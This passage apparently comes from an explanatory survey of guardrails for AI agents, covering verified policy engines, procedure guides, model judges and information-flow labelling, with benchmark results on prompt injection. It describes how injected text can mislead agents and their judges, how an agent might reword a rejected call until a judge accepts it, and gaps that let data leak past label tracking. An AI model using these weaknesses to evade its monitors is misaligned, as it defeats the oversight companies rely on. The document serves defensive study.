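Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every history, the program's decision matches a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. This rules out bugs in how the program evaluates rules. The proof does not cover the policy's content, which a language model drafted from prose and people corrected by hand, or the step that turns a customer's free-form conversation into a record of consent. It also assumes that the connecting software reports the database's contents accurately and that every consequential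 call goes through LeanGuard. AWS has similar assurance for Cedar itself because it verified the design in Lean and tests the working code against the proven specification.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. In 1,390 runs without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, spread over 28 runs. There may have been more, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no forbidden calls, but this follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only calls that satisfy the same policy used to define violations.

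A language model also judged the runs against the benchmark's original prose policy, which is a less circular test. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its feedback. This comparison is approximate because the judge was one of the tested models and made mistakes. Task success fell slightly overall, from 72.7% to 70.9%, but fell more in the retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0%.

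The second benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to attacks. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, by the agent's own user, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. These figures overstate the protection a working company could expect, because the researchers gave the agents no permission to change anything. That restriction reduced success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5% overall, and to zero in travel, finance and legal work. Telecom is a fairer test, since its harmless tasks rarely involve changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

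After a denial, LeanGuard can return the violated rule with a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". On τ²-bench, agents made 719 blocked calls with this feedback, compared with 983 with a bare refusal. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. The feedback therefore mainly reduced useless retries.

LeanGuard's repair function searches for a similar call that the policy would allow and proves that the policy allows it, without using the model. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, in a median time of two milliseconds. In 64 of those 88 cases, it changed the refund's destination to the order's original payment method. The researchers have so far run repair only on recorded denials, so agents have never received its suggestions. A permitted call can also be the wrong one. For the third refund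 above, a repair could cut $190 to $120 to meet the daily limit, but a customer owed $190 would then be $70 short. People must therefore write a further condition that specifies which edits preserve the user's intent.

### Errors in the policy itself

An engine can apply every rule correctly and still allow harm, most simply because nobody wrote the rule that would have prevented it. Denial by default blocks any action that no rule permits, but it does not supply a limit missing from a rule that permits an action. The Cedar rule above, for example, allows any number of $190 refunds, including refunds on orders that the customer never placed. When Sankar and colleagues examined the runs that the judge still flagged under LeanGuard, they found requirements missing from their 45 rules, such as a limit on cumulative data top-ups.

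Translating a policy into rules can also make it too strict. Two of LeanGuard's rules for τ²-bench are stricter than the benchmark's written policy, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. Cedar Analysis might not catch such a rule, because an overly strict rule can still be consistent.

Some rules rely on unverified information from the model. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call's arguments, which the model writes. Checking the refund amount this way is safe because the refund tool pays the amount in the call. But if the model writes the wrong order date, the rule could allow a late refund, and the tool would still pay it. Unless the refund tool verifies the date, the engine should take it from the order database, as LeanGuard would.

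Dogwood and LeanGuard can block a harmful sequence of individually allowed calls, but only if somebody has anticipated it. The republished AWS article gives the example of an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. A rule against this is easy to write once the failure is known, but until then, separate permits to approve and to deny claims look reasonable.

Other conditions depend on meaning. A company may want refunds only for genuine complaints, but no field in the tool call records whether a complaint is genuine. The agent can also cause harm through what it writes to the customer. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it. The damage was in the text, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. AgentCore partly addresses this by letting a rule use a score from a separate detector of unsafe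 content or prompt attacks, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. The rule applies a fixed threshold, but its decision can still be wrong if the detector's score is wrong.

### PolicyGuide

Many company policies prescribe procedures in which some steps involve no tool call that an engine could deny. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to change a setting on the phone, and then check the result. An agent that skips the diagnosis breaks the policy even though it changes nothing in the company's database. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 54.0% of the requirements in τ²-bench's telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy and 3.6% in the retail policy.

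PolicyGuide addresses this by guiding the agent through the whole procedure. A language model converts the policy into a graph of steps and branches in advance, and people check the graph. A separate verifier model reads each new customer message before the agent replies. It finds the first step in the graph that the conversation has not yet satisfied and gives it to the agent as the next step. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them. The software stores the agent's position in the graph between turns, so progress does not depend on a model's memory of the conversation.

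The main test used GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier and ran every task four times. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded all four times. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same researchers, also uses a model but checks only calls that would change data.

| Domain | No guardrail | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
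| Telecom, 114 tasks | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuide raised average success across the three domains from 0.42 to 0.62. Almost all of its advantage over PolicyGuard came from telecom, where the order of steps matters most, and the retail gain was not statistically significant. Giving the agent the same graph in its instructions, without the verifier, helped much less. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, success was 0.325 with the graph alone, 0.675 with the full system and 0.250 with no guardrail.

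An agent can reach the right outcome despite skipping required steps, so Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in those 40 telecom tasks. Agents both reached the right outcome and followed the required procedure in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 17.5% with neither. In a small test with 20 airline tasks, simulated customers lied to obtain forbidden changes. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20.0% without a guardrail.

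PolicyGuard did better than PolicyGuide on the airline tasks where the agent should refuse a forbidden change. It succeeded in all four attempts on every task, while PolicyGuide did so on 91.7% of them. PolicyGuide is also advisory, so it intercepts the first unauthorised change after a customer's message but lets the change through if the agent immediately tries again. If its verifier fails, the agent carries on without it. The verifier can also misjudge whether a step has happened, and it adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation.

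A company could use PolicyGuide to steer the conversation and still put a policy engine in front of the refund tool. Kang and colleagues propose a similar setup for stricter settings. Fixed checks would cover requirements that people can write as formal rules, and a block would stay in force when the agent retries.

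## AI models that judge an action before it runs

A policy engine can compare a refund with a limit, but it can't determine whether a document contains trade secrets, or whether a user who asked an agent to "tidy the project folder" wanted the old drafts deleted. Companies use a model judge for such questions. This is an AI model that reads the proposed action, usually with some of the preceding context, and assesses whether it is acceptable. A judge can also assess what an agent writes to a customer, which LeanGuard's rules about tool calls could not do.

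A judge may need to see the user's request to tell whether an action is allowed. For *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) collected 4,897 tool calls from agents doing penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. In these tests, the same command can be legitimate on one machine and a crime on another that the client has excluded. Professional testers marked 7.7% of the calls as out of bounds. Judges that read only a general policy and the proposed call caught almost none of these, because the user's request set the limits.

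With more context, the best of eight judges reached an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1. Agreement among the human testers corresponds to an F1 of 0.78, so some of these judgments are hard even for experts.

### From a score to a decision

The harness holds the tool call and sends the judge a description of it. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the description contains the tool's name and arguments, up to 500 characters about the task and, where available, the last five reasoning steps. The judge must answer SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN. Software converts the answer into a risk score of 0.15, 0.85 or 0.55, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a further check. The designers chose these numbers, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean 85% of such calls are harmful.

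Other judges produce a continuous score, and the company chooses the threshold at which to intervene. Suppose a judge rates eight actions by Priya's agent from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Proposed action | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Send a customer her own invoice | Yes | 0.05 |
| Delete a duplicate ticket, as asked | Yes | 0.15 |
| Send an account summary to the wrong Novak | No | 0.30 |
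| Send a confidential draft contract to the supplier named in it | Yes | 0.40 |
| Delete tickets that Priya wanted archived | No | 0.55 |
| Send technical drawings to an approved repair firm | Yes | 0.60 |
| Post an unreleased design on a public forum | No | 0.80 |
| Forward the customer list to an unknown address | No | 0.95 |

| Block at or above | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
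|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold separates the two groups, because the misaddressed summary scores lower than the legitimate contract. The company could use two thresholds, blocking actions that score 0.70 or higher and asking a person to review those between 0.25 and 0.70. That would prevent every error if the reviewer always judged correctly, but half the actions would need review. The company could also return the judge's reason to the agent and let it try again.

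A confidence threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of six openly available guardrail models on three unfamiliar kinds of input. Each model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of more than 30 percentage points on at least one kind of input. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person for review would then let many confident mistakes through.

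### Text filters, single calls and whole histories

The smallest guardrail models are filters that classify text. *AgentTrust* (2026) cites Meta's Prompt Guard, which detects both prompt injection and attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. A filter can screen a web page before the agent reads it, but it doesn't assess what the agent does next. Filters trained on prompts and answers also do poorly at judging logs of an agent's actions. On one benchmark of such logs, Pham and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.07 for Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, compared with 0.71 for AgentDoG, a model built for agent logs.

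A judge that sees only one call at a time compares the proposed action with the user's request. It reads little text, so it needs little compute, but it can't detect harm that builds up over several steps. It also keeps no record of refusals, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that an agent could keep rewording a rejected call until the judge accepts it. Judges that read the whole history can catch both problems, but they need more compute and take in text from outsiders.

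*MAS-Guard* (2026) uses several checks. One looks for manipulation in the user's message, another looks for live instructions in tool results, and a third assesses whether the proposed call advances the user's task. The third check receives the earlier conversation, but its description of the proposed call omits the arguments. For Priya's email, that description would show that the agent was trying to send a message but not who would receive it.

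### ToolSafe

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called TS-Guard to read the whole history before every tool call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to injected instructions, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,193 labelled steps from agents' work. The model generated 16 answers to each example, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Each answer started with a score of 1 and lost a third of a point for every question it got wrong. Training on all three questions improved F1 and reduced false alarms compared with training on the safety rating alone.

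TS-Guard correctly judged 84.8% of test steps from AgentHarm, 95.0% from Agent Security Bench (ASB) and 91.7% from AgentDojo. The ASB figure is the least surprising, because the training data included other domains from that benchmark. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users. AgentDojo is close to the enterprise case, because injected text makes an agent misuse ordinary tools such as email.

These results count a "controversial" rating as unsafe. Mou and colleagues also report results with that rating counted as safe, which is equivalent to raising the threshold. Their AgentDojo figures imply these error rates:

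| Judge | "Controversial" counts as | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Unsafe | 11% | 7% |
| TS-Guard | Safe | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Unsafe | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Safe | 1% | 21% |

TS-Guard looks far better than GPT-4o under the stricter count. Under the looser count, a company that worries most about missing unsafe calls might prefer GPT-4o, even though it would block a fifth of acceptable calls.

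The researchers then put TS-Guard in front of working agents and compared two responses to a flagged call. One used LlamaFirewall, an existing framework that ends the task when it detects an attack. The other, TS-Flow, returned TS-Guard's analysis to the agent so that it could choose another action. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Setup | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
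|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, ending the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard, returning its analysis | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both responses stopped nearly all attacks, but feedback doubled the share of completed tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because LlamaFirewall also ran a separate text filter. In a further test on ASB that isolated the effect of the explanation, attacks on another agent succeeded 26.0% of the time when it received only TS-Guard's safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full analysis.

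### Predicting consequences with DreamGuard

An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step can look routine, but together they expose the file. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail designed for such cases, which predicts where an action will lead. A frozen language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers, and a small network uses them to update a compact summary of the run. The guardrail then predicts the next summary, without writing it out in words, and uses it to calculate one score for immediate harm and another for risk that is building up. It blocks the action if the immediate score is high and holds it if the combined score is high.

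The researchers set the thresholds using only safe runs. They took the highest score from each run and set each threshold so that a fixed share of runs would exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, for example, the hold threshold would be the 95th-lowest of these scores, so about 5% of similar safe runs would trigger a hold.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over many steps. On new SafetyDrift runs, it missed 3.7% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. When it intervened before the harmful step, it was 3.6 steps early on average. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it missed 23.1% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. False-alarm rates on two other benchmarks were 13.6% and 9.8%. A company would therefore need to reset the thresholds using its own agents'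 work.

In a small live test, a GPT-5.1 agent worked through 100 cases, of which 48 were unsafe. The agent stayed safe in 35 of the unsafe cases with DreamGuard, 32 with TS-Guard and 9 with no guardrail. The three-case difference between the two guardrails is too small to show that DreamGuard is safer. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either guardrail and 49 without one.

### A probability threshold before an action commits

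*Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an agent's calls before they change data. A language model converts the company's policy into yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code for dates and sums. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the code checks the booking records. A separate judge, Kev-27B, answers questions such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation, and gives a probability for each answer. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

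With this threshold, the judge rarely raises false alarms but misses many errors. On 260 labelled calls from airline tasks, the judge alone caught 32 of 101 wrong calls (a 68% miss rate) and flagged 2 of 159 correct ones (a 1.3% false-block rate). More accurate scoring would still have missed some wrong calls, because 42 of them failed none of the questions. The questions covered the company's policy but not everything the customer had asked for.

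The threshold also depends on the model. On shorter inputs, a smaller version of Kev caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at the 5% threshold and 16 at 10%, with no false alarms at either.

JevAct gives a flagged agent feedback and up to two chances to revise its call. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, it also checks whether the agent is giving up before trying the required steps. On these tasks, the share solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The gain did not appear when the researchers used a different model to simulate the customers. In the airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

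These results measure the whole system, and much of the benefit may come from the ordinary code. In a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 50% without JevAct, 57% with the judge's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with the full system. Flagging every call once, without checking it, did not help GPT-4.1 but helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full system did. A simple prompt to reconsider can therefore sometimes explain the improvement.

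### Delay and cost

A judge adds time to every call it checks. The researchers measured these times on different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful:

| Judge | Seconds per check | Delay over 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 | 0.5 seconds |
| TS-Guard | 1.36 | 27 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 40 seconds |
| Kev-27B | 2.72 | 54 seconds |
| AGrail | 8.75 | 175 seconds |

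AGrail is a guardrail agent that writes and works through a checklist for each action. Mou and colleagues say it takes about eight times as long per check as a guardrail model, but their measured times for AGrail and the guardrail model TS-Guard give a ratio of 6.4. Despite taking longer, AGrail had a lower F1 score on AgentDojo, at 0.58 compared with 0.86 for TS-Guard.

Feedback gives the agent more text to process, but it can also reduce the number of steps a task takes. On AgentDojo, TS-Flow increased the GPT-4o agent's input by 36% but cut the average number of steps per task from 6.4 to 3.8, because the agent spent less time on the attacker's instructions.

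Specialised judges can be much cheaper than general ones. *Think Before You Act* estimates that judging an airline task costs $0.0017 with Kev-27B and $0.0231 with GPT-4.1. The estimate for Kev-27B assumes a fully used graphics processor, so a company with irregular traffic would pay more. JevAct also saves money by checking only attempts to end the task and calls that change data, and by leaving arithmetic to code.

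### When the judge reads the attacker's text

The main objection to model judges is that the text that misleads the agent can also mislead the judge. If a supplier's email includes the line "the user has already approved this transfer", a judge that reads the whole history may also treat it as true. The low attack success rates in ToolSafe don't rule this out, because those attacks targeted the agent. Attackers who know about the judge can write text to mislead both, and tests of such adaptive attacks provide separate evidence. Judges also make mistakes without an attacker. When Sankar and colleagues audited the runs their judge had flagged, they found 18 cases where it had wrongly marked activating phone roaming as a violation, although trusted records showed that the line was abroad.

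One defence is to hide untrusted text from the judge. In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic must approve the agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, the critic analyses only metadata about each proposed action and compares it with the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that the agent makes a new plan if the critic rejects an action, and returns control to the user after repeated failures. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". A manipulated agent could still influence the critic indirectly, because the agent chooses the action that the metadata describes.

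Hiding text from the judge also removes evidence it may need. Without the customer record, for example, it can't determine which Novak Priya meant. Caldwell and colleagues tested a compromise in which a model summarises each tool result for the judge, but the summariser still reads the attacker's words and could pass them on. They also removed the agent's reasoning from most versions of the judge's input, in case a misaligned agent used it to argue for a bad action.

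A company can also use a different model as the judge, so that the agent doesn't assess its own proposals. The company can then replace the agent's model without changing the judge. This protects less well than hiding the text, because the same sentence may mislead both models. *Think Before You Act* cites a 2026 study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev, the commercial model that Kev imitates, made some of the same errors as ordinary language models.

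Fixed rules behind the judge limit the damage when the judge is wrong. Google combines the critic with restrictions on which websites Chrome's agent can interact with, and says the combination is meant to make attacks difficult and costly. In Priya's company, a judge could assess whether a complaint seems genuine, while a policy engine would still refuse any refund of $200 or more, however persuasive the complaint. Like PolicyGuide, JevAct needs such a rule behind it, because it lets a call through unchecked once the agent has used up its revisions.

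## Tracking sensitive data through an agent's work

Suppose Omar, who works in a company's personnel department, is allowed to open the salary file and email outside recruiters. An agent acting with his permissions opens the file and emails some of the salaries to a recruiter. A policy engine that evaluates one call at a time would allow both calls, because each is permitted on its own. The company objects only to salary data moving from the file into the email. A rule could block outside emails once the agent has opened the file, but it would also block emails that contain nothing from the file, and someone would have to write such a rule for each pairing of a sensitive source with an outgoing tool.

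Information-flow control (IFC) labels the data instead, and software passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from the data. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of IFC in 1976, and two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to agents.

### How labels combine

In FIDES, which comes from Microsoft, each item has a label for secrecy and one for trustworthiness, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. The secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read the item. The trust label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or altered it. Unlike a label on a stored file, these labels also apply to summaries, answers and tool calls that the agent produces from the item. If a summary draws on a file and a web page, its labels are:

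*readers*(summary) = *readers*(file) ∩ *readers*(page)

*trusted*(summary) = *trusted*(file) ∧ *trusted*(page)

When an agent summarizes two sources, only people who may read both may read the summary, and if either source is untrusted, the summary is too. Software can't reliably determine which parts of the input a language model used, so by default the model's output takes the combined label of everything the model has read.

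Before a tool call runs, the software can make two checks. The secrecy check permits a send only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The trust check permits a consequential action, such as a payment or an email, only if the data that prompted it is trusted. Neither check relies on a model's judgment, so a persuasive sentence in a web page can't change the result.

Data must be labeled before it can be tracked. Costa and colleagues labeled each email with its permitted readers, which they inferred from the sender and recipients, but they acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely.

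### A salary file, a web page and two emails

Omar asks the agent to compare the company's salaries with a pay survey on a public website. He also asks it to email the comparison to Lena, the finance director, and to send a recruiter a short note on market rates.

| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Salary file | Omar and Lena | Trusted |
| Web page with the survey | Anyone | Untrusted |
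| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Omar and Lena | Untrusted |

The email to Lena passes the secrecy check but fails the trust check, because text on the web page may have prompted it. The recruiter's note fails both checks, although it contains only public figures. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in the web page to send the salaries elsewhere, the resulting email would also fail both. A company that required messages to pass both checks would stop the attack, but it would also stop all of Omar's legitimate work.

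The company could instead let an email through if it passes either check, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Lena would then receive her comparison, since she is allowed to read the salaries, but the recruiter would still get nothing. The trust check alone is enough because, if no outsider's text has influenced the agent, the user presumably intended the release.

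That presumption fails for accidents. In Priya's case, the label on Jana Novak's record could name Jana as the only customer allowed to read it, and the secrecy check would then stop the email to the other Novak. But if the agent had read only trusted company data, the email would pass the trust check, and a company that needed only one of the two checks to pass would send it. Kolluri and colleagues designed their policy against prompt injection and don't try to prevent a model's own mistakes. A company that also worries about misaddressed emails should require the secrecy check every time.

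### Planning without reading the contents

Both of Omar's emails ran into trouble because one model read everything. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this with a method programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools, and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The software stores that text in named variables, which the planning model can pass between tools without reading their contents.

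Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that its planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where the contents of each variable came from and who may read them. For Omar's request, the program could look like this:

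```
salaries   = open_file("salaries.xlsx")
survey     = fetch_page("pay-survey.example")
comparison = ask_isolated_model("Compare the pay", [salaries, survey])
rates      = ask_isolated_model("Summarise the rates", [survey])
send_email(to=LENA, body=comparison)
send_email(to=RECRUITER, body=rates)
```

The variable `comparison` is labeled "Omar and Lena", while anyone may read `rates` because the isolated model produced `rates` from the survey alone. Both emails now pass the secrecy check. The decision to send them and the two addresses are trusted because they come from Omar's request, but the text of the emails isn't trusted. A hidden instruction in the survey could distort the text of either email, but it couldn't add a third email or change an address.

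Isolation alone is not enough if an agent takes an email address from an untrusted document. In an example that Willison takes from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, using the email address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with another, and the agent would send the document there without any change to its plan. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval unless the address is on a trusted list.

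CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool in its two benchmarks. A company has to do this modest job once per tool.

FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides a result in a variable only if the result's label is stricter than the label of what the planning model has already read, so the model still sees harmless results. The model can open a variable, but everything it writes afterwards takes on that variable's label. It can instead ask the isolated model a question with a limited set of answers. Suppose a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model answers yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction,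 and a policy can let the agent act on that answer. A second query puts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool unopened.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that software which tracks labels in this way can enforce "explicit secrecy", meaning that secret data never passes directly into something unauthorised people can observe. The property doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. None of the requests contains the number, but anyone with the site's access log can work it out by counting them. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would, in effect, ban every publicly visible call after the agent reads a secret.

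CaMeL has no comparable proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in its tracking. CaMeL tightens a variable's label only when the program executes an assignment to it. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a customer's balance is below a threshold. If the balance is not below the threshold, the second assignment never runs and `rich` keeps its public label. If the program then sends an email only when `rich` is true, anyone who receives it can infer that the balance is high. This is a gap in CaMeL's guarantee, but it would not be easy to exploit, because the planning model would have to write such a program without having read the attacker's text.

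Garby and colleagues built a language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes labels on. Their machine-checked proof covers all programs in the language, including code that a model writes during a task. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, an agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Exceptions in LLMbda require an explicit command, which a reviewer can find. In FIDES, by contrast, when a yes/no answer passes a policy, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak.

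CaMeL's policies also apply to one moment at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about whole runs, including requirements that something eventually happen, which CaMeL cannot naturally express.

Labels don't make the text itself accurate. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks data through a programming language's type system and doesn't need a separate planning model. In its only failure on AgentDojo, a user asked for one hotel, but an attacker had recommended another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The policy allowed users to see public reviews, so TACIT allowed the response. The problem is more serious for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), manipulated pixels deceived the agent even with the researchers'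 strongest additional check in place.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged to have been scored wrongly by AgentDojo or to have done no real harm.

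| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The label checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. Hiding the contents mainly helped the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Even so, average task success across the four areas was 50% with FIDES, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Part of this loss was intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust check forbids when the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls or confused variable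 names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's success in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The attack result depends on favourable labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts would pass the trust check. In the tests, FIDES also hid values only because they were untrusted, so the results don't show how well it would handle secret data such as Omar's salary file.

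Tests by other teams agree that few attacks succeed against CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and measured average attack success rates of 0.2% and 0.4% with two different models. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

Reports of CaMeL's task success vary much more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as comparable to an undefended agent's. Tallam and Miller put it at 67%, although the reference they give for this figure is to a different paper. *Kairos* measured roughly 37% to 41%, and in *SecureClaw* CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, or 30%. The teams used different models and software, which may explain some of the variation. Another likely cause is whether CaMeL's policy checks were on. When Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's banking tasks, switching on the checks halved CaMeL's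 task success. A high figure is therefore of little use to a company unless the checks were on during the test.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to judging these systems by lost tasks alone. Many companies require a person to approve every consequential action by an ordinary agent, while a system with labels needs approval only for actions that fail a check. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, the researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, including Prudentia, their extension of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations.

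| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels increase the amount of work an agent can do unattended. The comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise approve each action, but not for one that would let the agent run freely. It also assumes that reviewers always stop harmful actions, however many requests they handle.

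### Over-labelling

Labels only become stricter as an agent works. After it has read one secret file, everything it writes counts as secret, including a note that has nothing to do with the file. Researchers call this label creep. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks, a salary file it opened on Monday could prevent it from sending a public newsletter on Friday.

Splitting the work among several agents slows the spread of secret labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In the main experiments, they generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and counted the share of calls that introduced secret data or ran under a secret label. When four of the 20 calls introduced secrets, sending messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage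 points compared with direct communication, because the coordinator picks up the label from one agent's message and passes it on with the next message.

Using more agents lowered the share of affected calls, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But if every agent links directly to every other, the number of links grows quickly (5 agents need 10 links, and 20 need 190), and a company would have to monitor each one. Gregory and colleagues conclude that even the best arrangement leaves many harmless calls labeled secret. Their measure counts calls at risk of a block, so it doesn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

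Hidden variables are the most developed remedy within a single agent. They work best when the planning model never needs to read the variables' contents, as with Omar's two emails, and they take extra computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a version of CaMeL for screen-operating agents used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step. Another method, which Costa and colleagues describe but did not use, finds the parts of the input that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those parts alone, so the new answer needs only the labels of those parts.

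Some tasks still require an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a particular release of secret data, from endorsement, which lets an agent treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Prudentia offers endorsement. In one of its designers' examples, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten without asking for separate approvals. But if the email also contained a hidden instruction that the user overlooked, the endorsement would make that instruction trusted too, and the user would lose ten further chances to notice something wrong.

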